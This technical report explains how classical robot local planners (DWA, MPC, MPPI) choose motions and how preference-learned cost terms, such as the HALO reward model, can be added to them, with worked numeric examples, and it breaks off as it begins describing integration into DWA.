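# Adding learned preference costs to classical robot planners

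## How classical local planners choose a motion

A wheeled robot that navigates a building on its own usually relies on two programs. A global planner uses the map to plan a route to the destination. Several times a second, a local planner then picks the velocity or short trajectory that the robot will drive next. It uses fresh sensor readings, so it can respond to things that aren't on the map, such as a misplaced chair, a trolley or a person. Classical local planners generate possible motions, called candidates, assign each one a cost, and favour those with lower costs. Engineers define the cost by hand, using quantities such as distance to the goal, heading error and clearance from obstacles.

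Researchers have begun to combine this hand-engineered cost with models trained on people's judgements of robot behaviour. They want a robot that brakes for walls as reliably as before and also gives way to a pedestrian at a door, which nobody has written a formula for. How much a learned cost can change the robot's behaviour depends on how the planner chooses a motion. The planners considered here are the dynamic window approach (DWA), model predictive control (MPC), and a sampling-based form of MPC called model predictive path integral control (MPPI).

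### One cycle of the dynamic window approach

DWA dates back to *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996). In 1997, the same researchers reported in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* that the method had driven their robot RHINO safely among people at up to 95 cm/s. DWA is still one of the most common methods for local navigation, according to *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach* (Dobrevski and Skočaj).

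A candidate in DWA is a forward speed v paired with a turning rate ω. A robot that holds both constant drives along a circular arc, or a straight line if ω is zero, so each pair represents one short path.

In this example, a robot with a top speed of 1.0 m/s is driving straight ahead at 0.6 m/s. It can speed up or brake at up to 0.5 m/s², and it issues a new command every 0.2 seconds. Within one cycle its speed can change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 m/s, so the reachable speeds run from 0.5 to 0.7 m/s. If its turning rate can change at up to 2 rad/s², the reachable turning rates run from −0.4 to 0.4 rad/s. This rectangle of reachable velocities is the dynamic window that gives the method its name, and it shifts as the robot's velocity changes. The planner samples the window on a grid of five speeds and nine turning rates, which gives 45 candidates.

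Next the planner throws out every candidate from which the robot could not stop in time. A robot that brakes at a constant deceleration b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to come to rest. Turned round, this gives the test that Canh, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Multisensor Data Fusion for Reliable Obstacle Avoidance*, use in their restatement of the method:

v ≤ √(2 · distance · braking deceleration)

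Here "distance" means the distance to the nearest obstacle along that candidate's own arc, and a velocity within the limit is called admissible. (Canh and colleagues put a matching limit on the turning rate.) Suppose a box stands 0.36 m straight ahead. The limit for driving straight is √(2 × 0.36 × 0.5) = 0.6 m/s, so the planner rejects the straight candidates at 0.65 and 0.7 m/s and keeps the slower ones. If the nearest obstacle on an arc to the left is 1 m away, the limit there is 1.0 m/s and every reachable speed is admissible. If the box were only 0.2 m ahead, the limit for driving straight would be about 0.45 m/s. That is below the slowest speed the robot can reach within the cycle, so the planner would reject every straight candidate. If no velocity in the whole window is admissible, the robot stays on its previous curve, along which it can still brake, as described in *Formal Verification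 of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016).

Only now does the planner ask which survivor is best. The *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017), written for users of the Robot Operating System's navigation software, gives the same order for the DWA planner in that software: sample, discard the inadmissible, score the rest. The score is a weighted sum,

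G(v, ω) = α · heading + β · dist + γ · vel

and the planner picks the pair with the highest G. In the version that Canh and colleagues print, each part runs from 0 to 1. Heading is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the goal direction and the way the robot would face at the end of the arc. Dist is the distance to the closest obstacle divided by a chosen radius, capped at 1. Vel is the speed as a fraction of top speed. The positive numbers α, β and γ are the engineer's to set.

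If the goal is straight ahead beyond the box and the clearance term uses a radius of 1 m, one of the remaining candidates in the example, driving straight at 0.6 m/s, scores 1 for heading, 0.36 for clearance and 0.6 for speed. Another, a left-hand arc at 0.7 m/s that ends 18 degrees off the goal direction, scores 0.9, 1 and 0.7. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the straight line totals 0.77 and the arc 0.91, so the robot swerves. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the totals are 0.896 and 0.890, so the robot continues towards the box, which is allowed because it can still stop. It drives at the chosen velocity for one cycle, then repeats the process with a new window.

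The 1997 formula gives better candidates higher scores. Much recent work, including *Gradient Field-Based Dynamic Window Approach for Collision Avoidance in Complex Environments* (2025), instead selects the candidate with the lowest cost. The two conventions differ only in sign, and the rest of this report uses costs, where lower is better.

### What the braking rule takes for granted

The admissibility test is stricter than anything in the weighted sum, but it rests on an idealised robot in an idealised room. DWA assumes that the robot can set its velocity instantly and that obstacles stand still, as Mitsch and colleagues point out. A real robot has a reaction delay, and it may go on accelerating through that delay before its brakes come on. For a robot with maximum acceleration A and delay ε, their condition for safety with stationary obstacles asks for a distance greater than

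v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) · (A·ε²/2 + ε·v)

With the example's numbers (A and b both 0.5 m/s², ε = 0.2 s, v = 0.6 m/s), this comes to 0.36 + 0.26 = 0.62 m, compared with 0.36 m under the simple rule. Moving obstacles require even more room, and the proofs that cover them are discussed later with the other safety guarantees.

The test also depends on what the sensors put into the costmap, a grid around the robot in which each cell holds the cost of being there. The laser scanner used by Canh and colleagues covers a single horizontal plane, so it detected only the legs of a chair, and the planner miscalculated where the robot could go. The robot drove around the chair after they added data from two depth cameras to the costmap. The braking calculation was correct in both runs, so the error came from the incomplete map.

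Another weakness of DWA is that it doesn't look far ahead. In 2002 Stachniss and Burgard, in *An Integrated Approach to Goal-directed Obstacle Avoidance under Dynamic Constraints*, sent a robot down an office corridor and into a room on one side. With DWA, the robot was moving too fast to make the turn, so it stopped, turned back and then went in, taking 48.5 seconds. A planner that searched over sequences of velocities slowed the robot before the doorway and took 34.5 seconds. Burgard co-invented DWA, so the test is unlikely to have been biased against it. He and Stachniss acknowledge that DWA's evaluation function can be tuned to handle such a doorway, but say that this generally makes the robot perform worse in other situations.

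### Model predictive control

A local planner can avoid short-sighted choices by planning several commands ahead. Ögren and Leonard (2003), in *A Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, argued that DWA is already a kind of MPC because it optimises over a short future, applies the result for a moment and optimises again. Their own version requires every planned trajectory to be free of collisions and to end with the robot standing still, which they compare to driving a car slowly enough to stop within the visible part of the road. DWA's braking test serves the same purpose. Their practical motivation was that one can construct cases in which a DWA robot circles for ever or steadily moves away from its goal.

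In its general form MPC treats the robot as a system with a state x (position, heading, speed) and an input u (the command). A model f predicts the next state from the present state and input. At every control step a solver looks for the sequence of inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that solves the following problem, given here in the standard form set out by El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*:

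minimise  x(N)ᵀ P x(N) + Σ [ x(i)ᵀ Q x(i) + u(i)ᵀ R u(i) ],  summed over i = 0, …, N−1

subject to

- x(0) = the robot's current state
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)), the dynamics
- x(i) lies in the permitted set of states X
- u(i) lies in the permitted set of inputs U

N is the horizon, the number of steps the planner predicts. The bracket is the stage cost, which penalizes the robot at every step for being away from its goal (placed at x = 0) and for using effort. The term with P is the terminal cost, which depends on where the plan ends and stands in for all costs beyond the horizon. Q, R and P are weight matrices. X and U encode obstacles and speed limits.

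A robot on a straight track, 1 m from its goal, illustrates the mechanism. It plans two one-second steps ahead, with all weights equal to 1 and a speed limit of 0.5 m/s. Without the limit, the optimal plan would be to drive at 0.6 m/s and then at 0.2 m/s. The limit changes this to 0.5 m/s and then 0.25 m/s. The robot executes only the first step, which leaves it 0.5 m from the goal, and the solver then plans again from there. The new plan starts at 0.3 m/s instead of the 0.25 m/s previously planned for that second, because it looks one step further ahead. Applying only the first input before replanning lets the robot respond to things that have just appeared.

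Replanning at every step also makes the cost function hard to tune. If R, the weight on effort, rises from 1 to 4, the first command in the example drops to about 0.31 m/s. This is easy to calculate for a point on a track, but El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that for a real robot there is often no immediate relation between the parameters and the behaviour that emerges from replanning. Engineers therefore tune the weights by trial and error, watching how the robot behaves after each change.

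MPC can also fail because no solution satisfies all the constraints. A controller is recursively feasible if having a solution at one step guarantees that one exists at the next. Recursive feasibility and the conditions under which the robot settles at its goal both matter a good deal when someone changes the cost.

### Model predictive path integral control

Many MPC solvers use the gradient of the cost to reduce it, so they work best when the cost is smooth. MPPI doesn't need gradients because it simulates a large number of input sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost.

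Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, a manual page, gives the settings for an open-source implementation. The planner starts from the best input sequence of the previous cycle, makes 1,000 copies and adds random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s for forward speed. It then runs every copy through the robot's motion model for 56 steps of 0.05 seconds. Each simulated drive, or rollout, covers 2.8 seconds, or 1.4 m at the default top speed of 0.5 m/s. Scoring functions that Nav2 calls critics rate each rollout on criteria such as progress along the route, alignment with it and closeness to obstacles. The rollout's cost S is the weighted sum of the critics' scores.

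The planner turns costs into shares of influence. Rollout k receives

w(k) = exp(−S(k)/τ) / Σ exp(−S(j)/τ),  summed over all rollouts j

and the new input sequence is the average of all the sampled sequences under these weights. The number τ is the temperature. Near zero, the cheapest rollout takes everything. At a very high temperature the costs hardly count, and the result approaches a plain average. Nav2's default is 0.3.

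If three rollouts have costs of 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 and begin by turning at 0.2, 0.4 and −0.5 rad/s, then at a temperature of 0.3 their shares are 73%, 27% and 0.5%, and the robot turns at the weighted average, 0.25 rad/s. At a temperature of 3, the shares are 40%, 36% and 24%, and the turn rate falls to 0.10 rad/s because the worst rollout has a larger share. The shares depend only on the differences between costs divided by the temperature, so adding 100 to all three costs would change nothing.

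MPPI is attractive for adding a learned model because its scoring functions, or critics, do not have to be convex or differentiable, according to Nav2. A critic can be any program that takes a trajectory and returns a number, as long as it is fast. A thousand rollouts of 56 points produce 56,000 predicted states per cycle, and the suggested rate in Nav2 for that many rollouts is 50 cycles a second.

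If half the good rollouts pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average may run straight into it. Nav2 therefore ends each cycle by separately checking the averaged trajectory for collisions, by default over the next two seconds.

### Hard constraints and soft costs

All these planners combine hard constraints with soft costs. A hard constraint removes a candidate motion whatever its cost, as DWA's braking test and the sets X and U in MPC do. A soft cost is a penalty that other terms can outweigh, like the clearance term in DWA's score.

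Suppose a robot crossing a lobby has three candidate motions left to consider. The first squeezes along a wall with 0.2 m to spare. The second keeps well clear of the wall but cuts through a queue of people, where the gap is wide enough for the robot. The third is the most direct but runs into a parked trolley. The hand-engineered cost penalizes slow progress and small clearance. Someone now adds a penalty of 2 for cutting through a queue.

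| Candidate | Progress cost | Clearance penalty | Hand-engineered cost | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Through the queue | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Into the trolley | 0 | – | removed | removed |

Before the change, the robot goes through the queue, at a cost of 2.5. Afterwards, it goes along the wall because the new term outweighs the clearance penalty there, which hasn't changed. But the new term can't make the robot choose the candidate that hits the trolley, even with a bonus of 1,000, because the planner removes colliding candidates before it compares costs.

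A soft cost has the opposite limitation, because it cannot rule out a path. If the robot approaches the passage by the wall too fast and the braking test removes that candidate as well, only the path through the queue is left, and the robot takes it whether the penalty is 2 or 2,000. Anything the robot must never do should therefore be a constraint rather than a large penalty.

In practice, Nav2's cost critic adds 1,000,000 to the cost of a colliding rollout instead of deleting it, while the weights of the other critics mostly lie between 2 and 15. At a temperature of 0.3, the colliding rollout's weight is numerically zero as long as at least one other rollout is collision-free. If all the rollouts collide, the added million cancels out of their weights, and the choice among them depends on the remaining terms. The check on the final trajectory covers this case too, and Nav2 can retry a failed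 search before it reports total failure. Because the penalty is finite, a competing term of the same size could in principle offset it. No sensible engineer would write such a term by hand, but nobody chooses the range of a trained network's output, so one has to check it.

### What the hand-written cost leaves out

The cost terms described so far cover geometry and speed, so a pillar and a person at the same distance count the same in DWA's score. *TerraPN* (2022), a paper on driving over rough outdoor terrain, notes that DWA's formula also assumes a uniform, smooth surface. Dobrevski and Skočaj write that DWA does not address moving obstacles and depends heavily on the settings in its cost function, which stay fixed while the surroundings change.

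Tuning the weights α, β and γ would help with only some of this. If two candidate motions score the same for heading, clearance and speed, but one cuts off a woman pushing a pram, no choice of weights will separate them. Separating them requires adding a term to the sum that captures the difference.

Engineers can easily write some of these terms themselves, such as a penalty for coming within a metre of a person. Rules for giving way are harder to write. Who should go first at a door depends on who is nearer, who is moving faster, whether the person has seen the robot, and whether they are holding the door open for it. Each exception needs a new rule, and the rules begin to interfere with one another. Yet most people who watched two recordings of the robot at that door could say at once which one they preferred. El Hasnaouy and colleagues address the same difficulty in MPC, where the designer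 may have no explicit measure of good behaviour and only human judgement to go by. They ask a person to compare pairs of trajectories and fit the objective function to the answers. A preference reward model is a function trained in this way to give higher scores to the options people prefer.

One could go further and let a neural network drive, with no planner at all. Dobrevski and Skočaj name the price: purely learned methods adapt to their surroundings but cannot guarantee a collision-free path for inputs unlike those they trained on. Adding a learned term to an existing planner is the cautious alternative. The braking test and the constraints stay where they were, and the model influences only the choice among the motions that pass them. (El Hasnaouy and colleagues take a middle course, in which the learned function becomes the entire MPC objective while the constraints remain.)

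In the additive version, each candidate c has

total cost(c) = hand-engineered cost(c) + λ × learned term(c)

The learned term is the model's output, signed so that lower is better. For a preference reward model, it is the negative of the reward. The engineer chooses the weight λ. The candidate c is a pair of velocities in DWA, a sequence of inputs and the resulting states in MPC, and a single rollout in MPPI, where the rollout's total cost replaces S in the exponential. With λ at zero, the planner is the classical one. As λ grows, the learned term decides more of the comparisons, but only between candidates that satisfy the hard constraints.

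## Learning a cost from human preferences

The learned term in that sum must be a single number for each candidate, but people judging the robot only say which of two options they prefer. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, chose such comparisons over ratings because people find them easier to make. The learning method must then find a function whose scores account for people's choices.

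### From pairs to scores

The usual starting point is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option x a hidden score h(x) and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h(A) − h(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An option that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. In robotics, an option is often several seconds of driving. Its score is then the sum of the rewards at each time step, as in the work of Wang and colleagues.

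Training reverses this calculation by finding scores from people's choices. Suppose 100 people watch two recordings of a robot at a door. In A it waits for a pedestrian, in B it goes first, and 73 people prefer A. Any two scores that differ by ln(73/27), or about 1, fit this result best. A planner also needs scores for options that nobody has watched, so a neural network (or a simpler formula with adjustable weights) computes h from a description of the option. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. Confident mistakes add the most to this loss. A choice that the model gave a probability of 73% adds 0.31, and one that it gave 27% adds 1.31.

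The formula uses only differences between scores, as MPPI does with rollout costs, so the comparisons can't fix a zero point and the planner doesn't need one. But doubling all the scores turns the 73% into 88%, so their spread reflects how consistently people answered. That spread has no natural relation to the metres and radians in the hand-engineered cost, which is one reason the weight λ is hard to choose.

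The model also assumes that all the answers come from one scale of scores, so it can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If half the people want the robot to wait at the door and the other half want it to go first, the two options get equal scores, as they would if nobody had a preference.

### Ranking more than two options

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: pick the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has the probability

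exp(score of the chosen option) / Σ exp(scores of all options still available)

and the probability of the whole ranking is the product.

Suppose the network scores three actions for a robot approaching a pedestrian: slow down (2), hold speed (1) and speed up (0). Slowing down ranks first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1) = 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. Holding speed then ranks above speeding up with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. Only one action is left for third place, so the full order has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. The reverse order has probability of about 0.02, and the other four orders share the rest. If an annotator gave the reverse order, the loss would be 3.7, compared with 0.7 for the most likely order, and training would adjust the network's scores to reduce it.

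With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that adding a constant to all the scores does not affect either model. The two models are also the main ones used to train chatbots on human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Starling, an early family of open chatbots, used a Plackett–Luce loss.

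One can also split a ranking into pairs and train on those. A ranking of three options yields three pairs, and a ranking of 25 yields 300. It is not settled whether this works as well as training on whole rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites a theoretical result that whole rankings make better use of the data, and a later result in which split pairs took less computation and worked better in practice. In the paper's own experiments, a vision-language model ranked three to five images of a simulated robot arm performing a task. Whole rankings and split pairs trained the arm about equally well, and in two of the three tasks one of them was the best preference-based method.

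The source of the rankings probably matters more than the choice between these losses. Katkuri and colleagues point out that people struggle to rank several options that differ only subtly. Nobody could reliably rank 25 slightly different velocities thousands of times. The best-known attempt to use such rankings in a navigation cost obtains them differently.

### How HALO makes its rankings

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that scores a pair of velocities using one image from the robot's forward camera. They intended it partly as an extra cost term for planners such as DWA and MPC.

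Most of their data come from SCAND, a public collection of drives in which people steered wheeled and legged robots around a university campus in Austin, Texas. The team annotated 25 of its 139 scenes (about 107,000 frames). The operators nearly always drove well, so the recordings contain few examples of what to avoid. To balance the data, the team recorded 116 more scenes (about 33,000 frames) with a legged robot. About 100 of these are short clips that end before the robot would have collided or done something unsafe.

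For each camera view, an annotator considers what the operator did and answers five yes/no questions:

- Can the robot turn left?
- Can it turn right?
- Can it decelerate?
- Can it accelerate?
- Is it in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally?

Annotators could step through the frames and keep their previous answers until something changed, such as a pedestrian coming into view. The 140,000 labelled frames therefore contain far fewer separate judgements.

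A formula then turns the answers into a ranking. It starts from a reference action with speed v* and turning rate ω*, normally the one the operator chose. Around this action HALO lays a grid of five speeds and five turning rates, and gives each of the 25 combinations a share proportional to

exp(−|v − v*| / τ_v) × exp(−|ω − ω*| / τ_ω)

This is a Boltzmann distribution with the same form as the rollout weights in MPPI. It uses distance from the reference action instead of cost, and has separate temperatures for speed (τ_v) and turning rate (τ_ω).

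Suppose the operator drove straight ahead at 0.6 m/s, the grid steps are 0.1 m/s and 0.2 rad/s, and the temperatures are 0.1 m/s and 0.5 rad/s (invented values, for illustration). Each action then gets the following share:

| Difference in speed | Same turning rate | 0.2 rad/s away | 0.4 rad/s away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 m/s | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 m/s | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

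The operator's action ranks first, followed by all the turns at the operator's speed, and then the actions that change speed. With temperatures of 0.5 m/s and 0.1 rad/s instead, all five straight-ahead actions would rank above every turn. The temperatures therefore determine which departures from the operator's choice count as small.

The annotator's answers to the first four questions set these temperatures. If the answers favour a direction, HALO chooses the temperature so that this direction receives at least 95% of the total share along its axis. If they favour none, a higher temperature flattens the distribution. The printed formula can't fully achieve this because it depends only on the size of the difference from ω*. On an evenly spaced grid, a turn of 0.2 rad/s to the left and one to the right therefore always receive the same share. Seneviratne and colleagues don't explain how one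 side comes to hold 95%. Presumably their code contains a step missing from the formula.

If the annotator marks a scene as dangerous by answering yes to the fifth question, a corrective action, typically a slower speed and a sharp turn, replaces the operator's action as the reference. For example, when a clip ends just short of a wall, the ranking centres on braking and turning away.

HALO also multiplies all 25 shares by a factor that depends on the scene. In a safe scene, the factor is 1 plus the number of yes answers to the first four questions, so it lies between 1 and 5. In a dangerous scene, it is −1 divided by that sum. A positive factor doesn't change the order of the actions, so it can affect the model only through an auxiliary loss that compares the sizes of scores. A negative factor reverses the order. With two yes answers, for example, it equals −1/3, which turns the reference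 action's share of 15.4% into −0.051 and the smallest share, 0.9%, into −0.003. The reference action, which is the correction here, would then rank last, yet Seneviratne and colleagues state that it always ranks highest. They most likely rank the actions before applying the factor and use the sign only to mark the scene as bad. Anyone who rebuilds the method from the equations should check this, because applying them literally would train the robot to avoid the correction.

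Training then minimises the Plackett–Luce loss for the ranking of the 25 actions. A network that gave all the actions the same score would treat every order as equally likely and have a loss of ln(25!), about 58 per frame. The team prefers this loss to pairwise training because it avoids 300 comparisons per frame, but here those comparisons would take only computing time, because the formula has already produced the order.

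### Who did the comparing

The annotators mostly judge what the robot *can* do, and the formula then ranks the actions, so no one directly compares two actions and says which is better. In a scene without danger, the operator's action ranks first and the others are ranked by their distance from it. HALO's labels are therefore best seen as softened imitation, with human corrections in dangerous scenes. If the operator drifted too close to a bench and the annotator didn't correct it, the model learns to favor drifting close to benches.

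*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, collected the direct comparisons that HALO lacks. Annotators saw pairs of trajectories drawn over the same SCAND image and chose the safer or more appropriate one. Each image had four candidates: the recorded path, two rotated copies and one alternative that followed an annotator's hint about which side to favour. This gave six pairs per image and 1,127,520 in total. Two of the eight annotators labelled each scene, and they agreed 79.3% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model trained on their answers picked the preferred trajectory in 83% of the test pairs that had a clear winner. Annotators sometimes preferred an alternative to the path the operator had driven. The team lists joystick noise, delay and operator bias among the flaws of recorded drives, all of which would also affect HALO's reference actions. They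 used the new reward to retrain networks that steer the robot directly, but did not test it as a cost in a planner.

Other researchers have instead removed the human annotators. *SPLC* (2026), on robots in crowds, labels each pair of trajectories by a fixed priority order over two measures, human–robot safety and progress to the goal, on the grounds that human annotators are subjective. These labels are consistent and cheap to produce, but a model trained on them can learn only what the rule contains, so it doesn't help with the doorway etiquette that nobody could write down.

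Learning from demonstrations requires no comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function under which an expert's recorded drives are good choices. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem ill-posed because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal (a reward of zero everywhere fits any drive). A common remedy is to assume that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. This resembles the Bradley–Terry model but compares the expert's trajectory with all the others the expert could have driven. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this assumption to learn a reward map for a narrow crossing from only 15 demonstrations in simulation, plus artificial variations on them. A conventional collision-avoidance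 controller then followed the path that scored best on the map. Demonstrations need no labelling, but Wang and colleagues warn that good ones are expensive and seldom include collisions, so a robot may learn to drive comfortably but not safely. Preference data can include bad drives because people label them as bad. *CREStE* (2025) brings this advantage to inverse reinforcement learning by asking an operator to pick out poor alternatives to the demonstrated path.

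### From a camera image to one number

HALO's network has to give different scores to different actions for the same image. It does this by weighting the parts of the image that lie along the robot's path.

The 224 × 224 pixel image first goes through DINOv2, a large vision network trained on images without labels. DINOv2 divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and represents each as 384 numbers. Training on the navigation data does not change DINOv2's weights, which is a sensible precaution because there are only 141 scenes and many frames are nearly identical. A few trainable layers then combine information across the patches.

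Separately, HALO simulates the path the robot would follow under the candidate velocities and projects it onto the image. The projection is a homography, a mapping from one plane to another, so it treats the ground as flat. The result is a 32 × 32 mask with ones along the path and zeros elsewhere. A small convolutional network converts the mask into 256 relevance weights between 0 and 1, one for each patch, and HALO multiplies each patch's features by its weight. It then combines the weighted features into a single list of 384 numbers, which a final small network reduces to one number, the reward.

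If a man is standing to the left of the robot, the mask for a left-hand arc runs towards him, and the patches that show him can weigh heavily in that arc's score. The same patches can count for little in the score for an arc to the right. The patch features don't depend on the action, so a planner needs to compute them only once per image, however many candidate arcs it scores.

The inputs also limit what the reward can express. They don't include the destination, so the planner's own terms have to bring the robot to its goal. They don't include earlier frames either, so the model can't measure how fast a pedestrian is walking and has to rely on cues such as posture. The reward had mixed results when added to DWA on a real robot, as the next section describes.

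### Scoring whole trajectories

HALO scores a single pair of velocities, whereas MPC compares sequences of inputs and the states they lead to. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, train a function σ that gives a whole trajectory one number, with lower values for better trajectories. They treat the task as classification: given trajectories T and S, predict which one the person prefers. The predicted probability is

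P(T over S) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(T) − σ(S)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the sign reversed, so σ is already a cost.

σ scores each trajectory separately, and in any pair, the one with the lower score is the predicted favourite. An MPC solver that minimises σ under the usual constraints therefore finds the trajectory that people are predicted to like best among all those the robot may drive. A standard classifier that takes both trajectories as input might predict people's answers just as well, but it would not give the planner a cost to minimise.

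The robot on a straight track from the previous section shows how a preference changes the weights. The robot is 1 m from its goal, and a person compares two plans. The brisk plan drives at 0.6 and then 0.2 m/s for one second each, and the gentle plan drives at 0.3 m/s for both seconds. The cost σ is the sum of the squared distances to the goal after each second plus r times the sum of the squared speeds. With r = 1, the brisk plan costs 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 and the gentle one 0.65 + 0.18 = 0.83, so the model gives the gentle plan a 44% chance of being preferred. If the person prefers the gentle plan, training raises the effort weight r, which the person doesn't need to know about. At r = 4, the costs are 1.80 and 1.37, and the gentle plan's chance rises to 61%.

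Krupa and colleagues gave σ the usual quadratic form, with matrices Q and R for states and inputs. They tested it on a simulation of three masses joined by springs, for which the two matrices have 24 free parameters. A formula, instead of a human, labelled one trajectory in each pair as preferred. In the first test, this was the trajectory with the lower value of a hidden quadratic cost. The learned σ correctly predicted 92% of 500 new comparisons after 20 labelled pairs, and 99.8% after 1,000. In the second test, the preferred trajectory was the one that settled faster. A quadratic cost can't reproduce this criterion exactly, and accuracy levelled off at around 94 to 95%. The learned functions also worked well when used for control in simulation.

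These percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because *random* matrices already predicted about 83% of the comparisons in both tests. The likely cause is that each trajectory started from its own random state. A trajectory that starts close to the goal usually beats one that starts far away, whatever the weights are. In their follow-up paper, El Hasnaouy and colleagues pair only trajectories with the same starting state. To explain why, they compare the best possible trajectory from a distant start with one that begins at the goal and stays there. Anyone would prefer the second, but that preference gives no information about how good the first is compared with other routes from its own start. A local planner only compares candidates that begin at the robot's present state, so its training data should do the same. HALO meets this condition, since all 25 actions in a ranking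 belong to one image.

Learned weights can also predict preferences well and still differ from the true weights. In the first test, the hidden Q and R were diagonal, while the learned matrices typically had large off-diagonal values but still ordered the trajectories almost perfectly. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same effect with simulated car passengers. The learned weight on motion sickness stayed small, in part because acceleration, which has its own weight, also causes it. Different divisions of weight between the two can explain the same choices, so a small weight on motion sickness doesn't prove that passengers don't mind feeling sick.

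Such a cost can also be trained with a margin loss instead of the logistic formula. In *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025) require the preferred option's cost to be lower by a fixed margin, and penalise the model only when the difference is smaller. Their example is allocating COVID-19 patients to hospitals, again with simulated preferences. A neural network takes the situation as input and outputs the coefficients of a quadratic cost that is convex by construction, meaning that it has no misleading local minima. The original constraints stay in place, and a standard solver can still handle the problem. A robot planner could use the same method, but a margin loss yields no probabilities, so nobody could check the model's confidence against how often people agree.

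### Choosing which pairs to show

Human answers are slow to collect, and Krupa and colleagues needed hundreds of them before the learned controllers outperformed those that had generated the data. Active learning reduces the number of answers needed by selecting which questions to ask. Wang and colleagues applied it to social navigation in 2022, using a program that showed people the pairs for which the current reward model's predictions were least certain.

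The two strategies of El Hasnaouy and colleagues differ in where the pairs come from. The pool-based strategy picks from a stock of recorded, unlabelled pairs. It measures uncertainty as 0.5 − |P − 0.5|, which is highest when the model gives each trajectory an even chance of being preferred. Two nearly identical trajectories always get close to even chances, but the model learns almost nothing from a person's choice between them. The strategy therefore multiplies uncertainty by a measure of variety, which is the distance from the pair to the nearest labelled pair plus the distance between its own two trajectories. A pair with P = 0.5 and distances of 1 and 0.1 scores 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Another with P = 0.6 and distances of 1 and 2 scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the person sees the second pair first.

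The other strategy, query synthesis, creates new pairs of runs during learning. It picks a starting state far from those used before, then runs the MPC with the latest learned cost and a randomly chosen earlier controller from that state. The person says which run was better, and the program retrains the cost and adds the new controller to the collection. Each question tests whether the latest controller is better than an earlier one. El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy has no mechanism for exploring, and it can get stuck with a mediocre cost.

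Both strategies started with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more through queries. The researchers compared each resulting controller with one trained on 300 labelled pairs, using the same simulated masses and the preference for fast settling. Over 200 starting states, the simulated judge preferred the pool-based controller to the 300-label one in 101 cases and the query-synthesis controller in 98, so 40 labels did about as well as 300. However, in every round the researchers trained two versions of the cost and kept the one that performed better on a set of test runs. They note that with a real person, each of these selections would need another question, which brings the total to at least 60.

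Savings of this kind depend on the task and on how the program rates a question. *CRED* (2026) lists several criteria in use, including how much an answer is expected to reveal about the reward weights and how uncertain the predicted rewards are. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulation study, random questions took 958 answers to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%. Choosing questions by their expected information took 563 answers, and focusing on cases near the boundary between preferred and rejected took 413. When answers were noisier, every method needed more of them, but choosing the questions saved a larger share.

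## Adding the learned term to the dynamic window approach

Researchers added learned costs to local planners long before HALO. *Robot Local Navigation with Learned Social Cost Functions* (Pérez-Higueras, Ramón-Vigo and colleagues, 2014) added one to the planner of FROG, a tour-guide robot intended for the Royal Alcázar in Seville. That planner was a version of Trajectory Rollout, which works much like DWA. The team used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the cost from an overhead recording of pedestrians. One version of the cost depended on the position and orientation of the nearest person, and another on how densely people filled three areas in front of the robot. The team tuned the learned cost's weight by hand.

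They then drove the robot past people four times with each version. When the people stood still, the plain planner came within 0.82 m of someone on average. A conventional hand-written cost for personal space raised this distance to 1.05 m but lengthened the drive from 51 seconds to 71. The learned cost, applied to everyone present, kept the robot 1.69 m away and took 59 seconds. When the people walked, the closest distances were 0.20 m for the plain planner, 0.38 m with the hand-written cost and 0.60 m with the learned one. When the learned cost counted only the nearest person, the distance was 0.20 m, the same as with no social cost. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues described the improvement as "not very significant" and suspected that the local planner could not find the best action.

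### Where the term enters the cycle

The learned term enters the DWA cycle at the scoring step, where it is added to the sum for each candidate that passed the braking test, and the rest of the cycle does not have to change.

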